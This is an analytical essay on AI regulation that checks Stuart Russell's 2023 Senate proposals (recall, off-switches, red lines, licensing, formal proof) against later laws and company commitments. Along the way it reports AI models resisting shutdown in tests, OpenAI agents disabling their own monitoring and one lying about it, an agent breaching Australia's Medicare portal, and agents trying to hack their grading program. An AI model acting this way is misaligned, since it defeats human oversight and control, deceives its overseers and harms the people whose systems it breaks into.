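A high-risk system already on sale when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Officially, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Commission should have provided guidance and enforcement staff instead of reopening a law whose main provisions did not yet apply. EDRi also thought that lawmakers had added the new bans in a rush. The standards were indeed late, but the delay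 also means that nobody will know until 2028 whether the stop function works in practice.

### Promises in Seoul and a veto in California

The main limits on the behaviours that most worried Russell are the companies' own promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each agreed to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider the risk from a model intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. One advantage of thresholds over recall is that they depend on what a model could do, so they can stop a release before anybody is harmed.

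But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether its model has reached them and faces no penalty if it ignores them. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, but listed autonomous replication, the first of Russell's examples, only as a topic for research. It also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones. The grade for self-replication, hacking and help with biological weapons is *voluntary*, although some of the laws on general-purpose models now require companies to assess such risks.

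California came closest to requiring an off-switch for frontier models. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and all copies of the model under its control. Wiener had limited the requirement to those copies because developers of open models objected that they could not shut down copies other people had downloaded. Russell supported the bill in a public letter with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

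Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a company was using its model in a risky setting. He did not criticise the shutdown requirement. His point about size looks stronger now, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the bill's computing threshold, according to Jared Kaplan's account of the company's training. But it does not count against Russell's approach, which forbids behaviours whatever the size of the model. The grade for the Californian off-switch is *proposed only*.

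### Do models accept shutdown?

An off-switch is of limited use if the system can disable it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research tested this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the tasks, even when instructed not to. In one version of the test, a model did so in 97% of trials.

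It is less clear why the models resisted shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. This suggests that they resisted in order to finish the task rather than to survive. Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced some models' resistance but did not end it. For an off-switch, the motive matters less than the models' ability to interfere with the mechanism. Russell asked for a "demonstrably effective" mechanism, and one that depends on the model's cooperation would not qualify.

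Similar behaviour has since occurred outside the laboratory. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News (2026) described two more in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them later falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

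The clearest test of Russell's rule came in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Russell wanted systems withdrawn immediately for several behaviours, including breaking into other computers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began to plan stricter rules. OpenAI went on selling its models. Under Russell's rule, OpenAI would have had to find the cause before selling the system again, but it would also have had a stronger reason to keep quiet about the breach.

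At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal noted that Microsoft's term for a termination mechanism was "safety brakes". In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal (2026) described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027. The code addresses the fault that Palisade found, but it covers how a model should behave, so a company would still need a switch that works when a model doesn't comply.

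### Person or machine

The right to know whether one is talking to a machine has fared best of all Russell's proposals. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the 2026 amendments did not postpone this duty. Russell wanted an "absolute" right, but the Act makes exceptions where it is obvious that the system is AI and for some systems that the police use to detect crime.

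In the United States, the right to know whether one is talking to a machine depends on the state. California has banned undisclosed bots since 2019, but only where somebody uses them to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. A 2024 Utah law requires some businesses to answer truthfully when a customer asks whether they are talking to a machine. Since November 2025, New York has required "companion" chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to remind users regularly that the chatbot is not human. A similar Californian law took effect in January 2026. The grade is *binding and in force*, though with large gaps in America.

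Enforcement may be the weak point. Russell told the senators that companies were committing hundreds of billions of federal crimes a year, possibly a trillion, by making automated calls to people on the national Do Not Call list. He greatly overstated the number. The call-blocking company YouMail counted about 55 billion automated calls of all kinds in 2023, many of them legal. His point was that a clear rule achieves little if nobody enforces it, and a chatbot that hides what it is will be harder to trace than a phone call.

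### Decisions to kill

Russell also wanted to ban algorithms that can decide to kill people, and not only in war. He imagined a front-door security camera with a weapon attached. He suggested that the simplest rule would be to bar computers from controlling any physical device designed to inflict harm. That rule is extremely broad, since it would seem to cover guided missiles and the systems that shoot them down.

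Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2017. They meet under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so a single state can block agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, with Russia among the three opposed. The experts have a draft text, but no treaty was in force by December 2026. American policy requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which restricts autonomous weapons without banning them. The grade is *proposed only*.

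Agreement on nuclear weapons proved easier, as Russell had predicted in a footnote. He pointed out that the United States and China had each said that AI should not decide to launch them. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The grade is *voluntary*, because neither country can check what the other does. In the footnote, Russell had also suggested a broader ban on AI anywhere in the launch chain. The joint statement does not rule out AI that detects an attack or advises the person deciding, and a false warning from such a system could be as dangerous as an automatic launch.

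### The call for red lines

Russell's idea returned most publicly on 22 September 2025, when the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people, including Russell, Bengio and Hinton, signed it, asking governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI organised the call with two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society.

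The American response came two days later at the Security Council, where Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The organisers had not asked for a world regulator, but an enforceable agreement needs somebody to verify it. The call could also be criticised for not settling which behaviours to forbid. The organisers offered examples, including self-replication and AI control of nuclear weapons. Leaving the choice to governments made the call easier to sign but harder to act on.

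Another common objection is that red lines would hold back useful technology. Russell told The Verge that countries could have AI for medical diagnosis and economic growth without building AGI that nobody knows how to control. Some red lines, such as the one on nuclear launch, would not hold back useful technology, but a strict rule against defamation would remove chatbots people already use.

In 2023 Russell argued that states should be able to agree on AI because they had agreed on nuclear safety and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. CFCs leave traces in the atmosphere that any country can measure, but a model can run in a data centre without anyone outside knowing. By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any red lines.

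## Licences, a regulator and proof of safety

A recall requires a regulator that has the power to order it and knows which systems exist and who runs them. Russell therefore called licensing and registration a prerequisite for effective regulation. A licence gives a company permission to operate, which the government can withdraw, while registration only puts hardware, a system or a training run on record. Russell did not expect either to be a heavy burden. He wrote that American restaurants need about ten permits to open, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open every year. The comparison is too reassuring, because a kitchen inspector knows how cold a refrigerator should be, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a language model.

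Besides speed, Russell's reasons for wanting a federal agency included bringing AI expertise into government. He also thought the United States could not take part effectively in global coordination if several agencies and committees shared the responsibility. He left open whether the international body should resemble the one for atomic energy, civil aviation or shipping. Some observers also wanted a research organisation like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Russell thought it would complement a regulator, since every country gains from progress on safety.

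### Two kinds of proof

Russell asked for proof in two senses. The first is a legal duty on providers to show that a system is safe before selling it. This leaves open what counts as evidence; drug companies, for example, meet a similar duty with clinical trials. The second is formal proof, one kind of evidence, which is a machine-checkable mathematical demonstration that software has a stated property. A government could impose the duty but accept test results, and a company could publish a formal proof voluntarily. Russell wanted the legal duty immediately and expected formal proof to take longer.

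His plan for safer hardware depends on formal proof. An ordinary computer runs any program unless its security software recognises the program as malicious. Russell wanted computers that run nothing unless they know it to be safe. The change would happen in stages:

1. Chip makers build a check into the hardware. At first, the computer looks only for the cryptographic signature of an authorised software producer, which shows who made the program and that nobody has altered it since.
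2. Later, each program must come with its own proof of safety. Russell cited "proof-carrying code", a technique that the computer scientist George Necula published in 1997. Somebody sets a rule, for example that a program may never read memory outside its own area, and the producer supplies a proof that the program obeys it.
3. Before running the program, the computer works out from the code what the proof has to establish, and then checks each step. Checking a proof is much quicker than finding one, and the computer does not need to trust the producer.
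4. The computer refuses to run any program that fails the check.
5. Software companies release new versions that work only on the new machines, which gives people a reason to replace their old ones.

Russell intended the plan to stop people who would ignore a licensing law. Such people can easily copy software, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. He told the senators that bad actors would need tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to develop their own hardware, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

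Russell considered proofs better than signatures because proofs do not require "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". The remark is awkward because he also wanted licences, and the objection applies to the first stage of his own plan, in which somebody has to decide which producers to authorise.

A more serious difficulty is that an LLM's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which a fairly short program loads as data. Even a computer-checked proof that the program never misuses memory would not show whether the model would help somebody make a weapon.

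### How far formal proof has come

Formal proofs about ordinary software now take much less work to write. Proving the central part of the seL4 operating system correct took 20 person-years of expert work. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault. The work needed to write proofs was a strong practical objection to Russell's plan in 2023, and that objection is much weaker now.

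Nobody has a comparable proof about how an LLM will behave. Researchers have proved properties of very small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did so for experimental networks designed to prevent collisions between aircraft, each with 300 artificial neurons. Russell put ChatGPT at 175 billion parameters. Size may not be the main obstacle, because there is no mathematical definition of helping a terrorist, whereas a rule about when an aircraft should turn is easy to express in numbers.

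Russell, Bengio and others proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers write a mathematical model of the world and prove that the AI's actions stay within safe limits in that model. The guarantee would be only as good as the model, and it would be extremely hard to model everything people might do with a chatbot's answers. A more modest approach is to prove things about the software around an LLM, for example that it never lets an agent open a network connection. That would help to enforce Russell's rule against breaking into other computers, and nobody would need to understand the LLM.

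### The missing criterion

Proof of safety before release can come from tests instead of mathematics, but the provider still has to know what to prove. Russell had no criterion for identifying systems that threaten human survival, and he added that nobody could identify the "precursor" systems that might lead to such a system if developed further. Amodei warned the senators that the whole regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp" if nobody could measure the risks.

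Russell's "so be it" means that the provider bears the consequences of this ignorance. That is reasonable when a company fails a known test, but without a test the company cannot know what would satisfy the regulator, and the rule amounts to a ban on anything the regulator suspects. Russell may have been willing to accept such a ban for the most advanced systems, since he thought further development towards AGI with existing safety methods was likely to lead to unacceptable risk.

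Lawmakers have mostly used computing power as a proxy for danger. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, while the main American laws use 10^26. Such a threshold is easy to apply before training begins, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. By 2026 most new Claude models fell below the American threshold.

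### Capture, open models and lost benefits

Blumenthal told the hearing that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and he proposed letting individuals sue AI companies directly. Amodei has also faced suspicions of capture. By 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would be accused of proposing strict rules to lock in his company's dominance. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took Anthropic's warnings seriously but argued that they should not become a pretext for entrenching American companies.

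A law can reduce this risk by exempting small companies. Anthropic's proposed legislation covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and exceed an earnings threshold. This protects start-ups, but the largest companies would still know the most about testing and so have great influence over the tests. Recall is less attractive to them than licensing, because it could put even a dominant company out of business.

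Open models weaken licensing much as they weaken recall. Bengio, long an advocate of open-source software, told the senators that Hinton had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if such bombs were software. Amodei had no objection to small and medium-sized open models but worried about much larger ones. By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that restricting powerful AI to a few developers concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They say governments should instead make society more resilient to misuse.

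Their argument is strongest for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair faults. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a country cannot immunise its population as quickly as a company can repair software. But an American licensing law would gain little time unless China had similar rules, because the best downloadable Chinese model is only about three months behind the best closed ones.

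The objection that regulation would delay AI's benefits is harder to answer than Russell allowed when he denied any real trade-off between safety and innovation. Amodei's father died of hepatitis C a few years before new drugs raised the cure rate from about 40% to 95%, according to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a report on Amodei's September 2026 interview with CBS. If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it will mean that some people die who could have been saved, and a safer system later won't help them. The best reply is that a regulator could approve specialised medical systems long before a general-purpose agent. How much this would reduce the loss depends on how much of the benefit specialised systems can deliver.

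### What the United States did

The main American measures since the hearing have been:

| Date | Measure | Main requirement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Licences for developers of advanced models | *Proposed only* |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | Reports to the government on large training runs | *Enacted but repealed* |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing before release | *Proposed only* |
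| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | *Binding and in force* |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with a new state oversight office | *Enacted but delayed* |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | *Voluntary* |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and a new federal department | *Proposed only* |

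The Blumenthal-Hawley framework came closest to Russell's whole scheme. Under it, an independent oversight body would have licensed developers only if they tested models before release, managed risks and reported incidents. The senators published the framework about six weeks after the hearing, but Blumenthal had proposed most of it before Russell spoke.

The two senators' 2025 bill dropped licences and gave the testing to the Department of Energy. A company that released an advanced model without taking part in the tests would have been fined at least $1 million a day. The bill did not set a pass mark, so a model could do badly and still go on sale.

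Biden's order was the closest the United States came to registering training runs. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any run above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them. The order did not give anyone the power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

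California and New York then acted on their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Neither state requires a company to obtain permission before releasing a model.

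Congress and the president have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump tried to block state regulation by executive order that December, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. By March 2026 Trump had accepted some regulation on matters such as child safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that a federal law should override state rules only on the safety functions that law covers. In November Amodei wrote that such a law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and called it "absurd" to override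 state laws without a federal law to replace them.

The federal government also restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, although Congress had passed no licensing law for AI. Such a law would give companies criteria in advance and a way to appeal.

The White House Accord, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, again relies on promises. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must hire auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what the auditors should check.

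That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far stricter bill that would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies that broke the law could be closed, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also prohibit systems with certain "precursor" traits, so Sanders and Casar attempted the definition that Russell had thought impossible in 2023. Amodei told CBS that a complete ban was the wrong direction.

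### What other governments did

Europe has gone furthest towards registration. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data. If a model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office is the nearest equivalent to the agency Russell proposed, but companies do not need its approval to release a model.

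China's system is closer to licensing. Twelve days before the hearing, Chinese regulators published rules for generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. A company offering a public service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its system with the authorities. In practice, it can't launch the service until they accept the filing. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

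China also has a pass mark. Under guidance from 2024, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content. A government can therefore write a criterion if it chooses something easy to judge and tolerates failures, but a standard that allows 10% of answers to fail would be useless for preventing an AI system from giving instructions on making a biological weapon. The grade is *binding and in force*, though for aims very different from Russell's.

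No international regulator exists. Russell wanted governments to agree on the outline of one before the summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was planning for late 2023. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries including the United States and China acknowledged the risks but created no body to control them. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and other countries followed. The institutes test models and share research, but they cannot license a developer or order a recall. Britain and the United States later removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

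The summits continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Around the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Russell told NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make world leaders act. He said one chief executive had privately described such a disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. World leaders at the United Nations also called for coordination that month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, but asked for practical solutions. The grade for an international regulator is *proposed only*.

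### Slow down or certify first

In September 2026 two of the three witnesses from 2023 disagreed publicly about what should happen next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI was advancing much faster because it increasingly helped to build its own successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

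Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He stressed that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him.

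Russell replied in The Guardian that Amodei had started from the wrong end, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Internetua. He compared Amodei's approach to Boeing releasing a new aeroplane every year and hoping to have time to finish the tests. An aircraft, he argued, should enter service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He found some common ground in Amodei's statement that a model with certain capabilities should need certificates showing that it meets safety criteria.

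Russell thought the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI should be no more than about one in 100 million a year. He said some chief executives put the danger at one in ten or one in five. His standard is ten times stricter than the one he cited for nuclear reactors in 2023. Tests alone could not show that a system meets it, because they would have to run for about 300 million years without a failure. Aircraft makers can justify very small probabilities because they know how often parts fail and how they work together. Nobody has that knowledge of LLMs, so showing before release that one meets Russell's standard would require formal proof or a comparable scientific understanding.

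The main disagreement is that Russell would keep a model off the market until it had a certificate, while Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's plan has one clear advantage over certification before release. The OpenAI agents misbehaved while a program was grading their work, and a certificate for the finished product would have come too late to prevent that. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the danger earlier, though they would also have needed the power to stop the work.

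In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation in November. He asked for compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubted that one country could achieve this alone. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought it would take many years to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than America's lead over China. They wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead.
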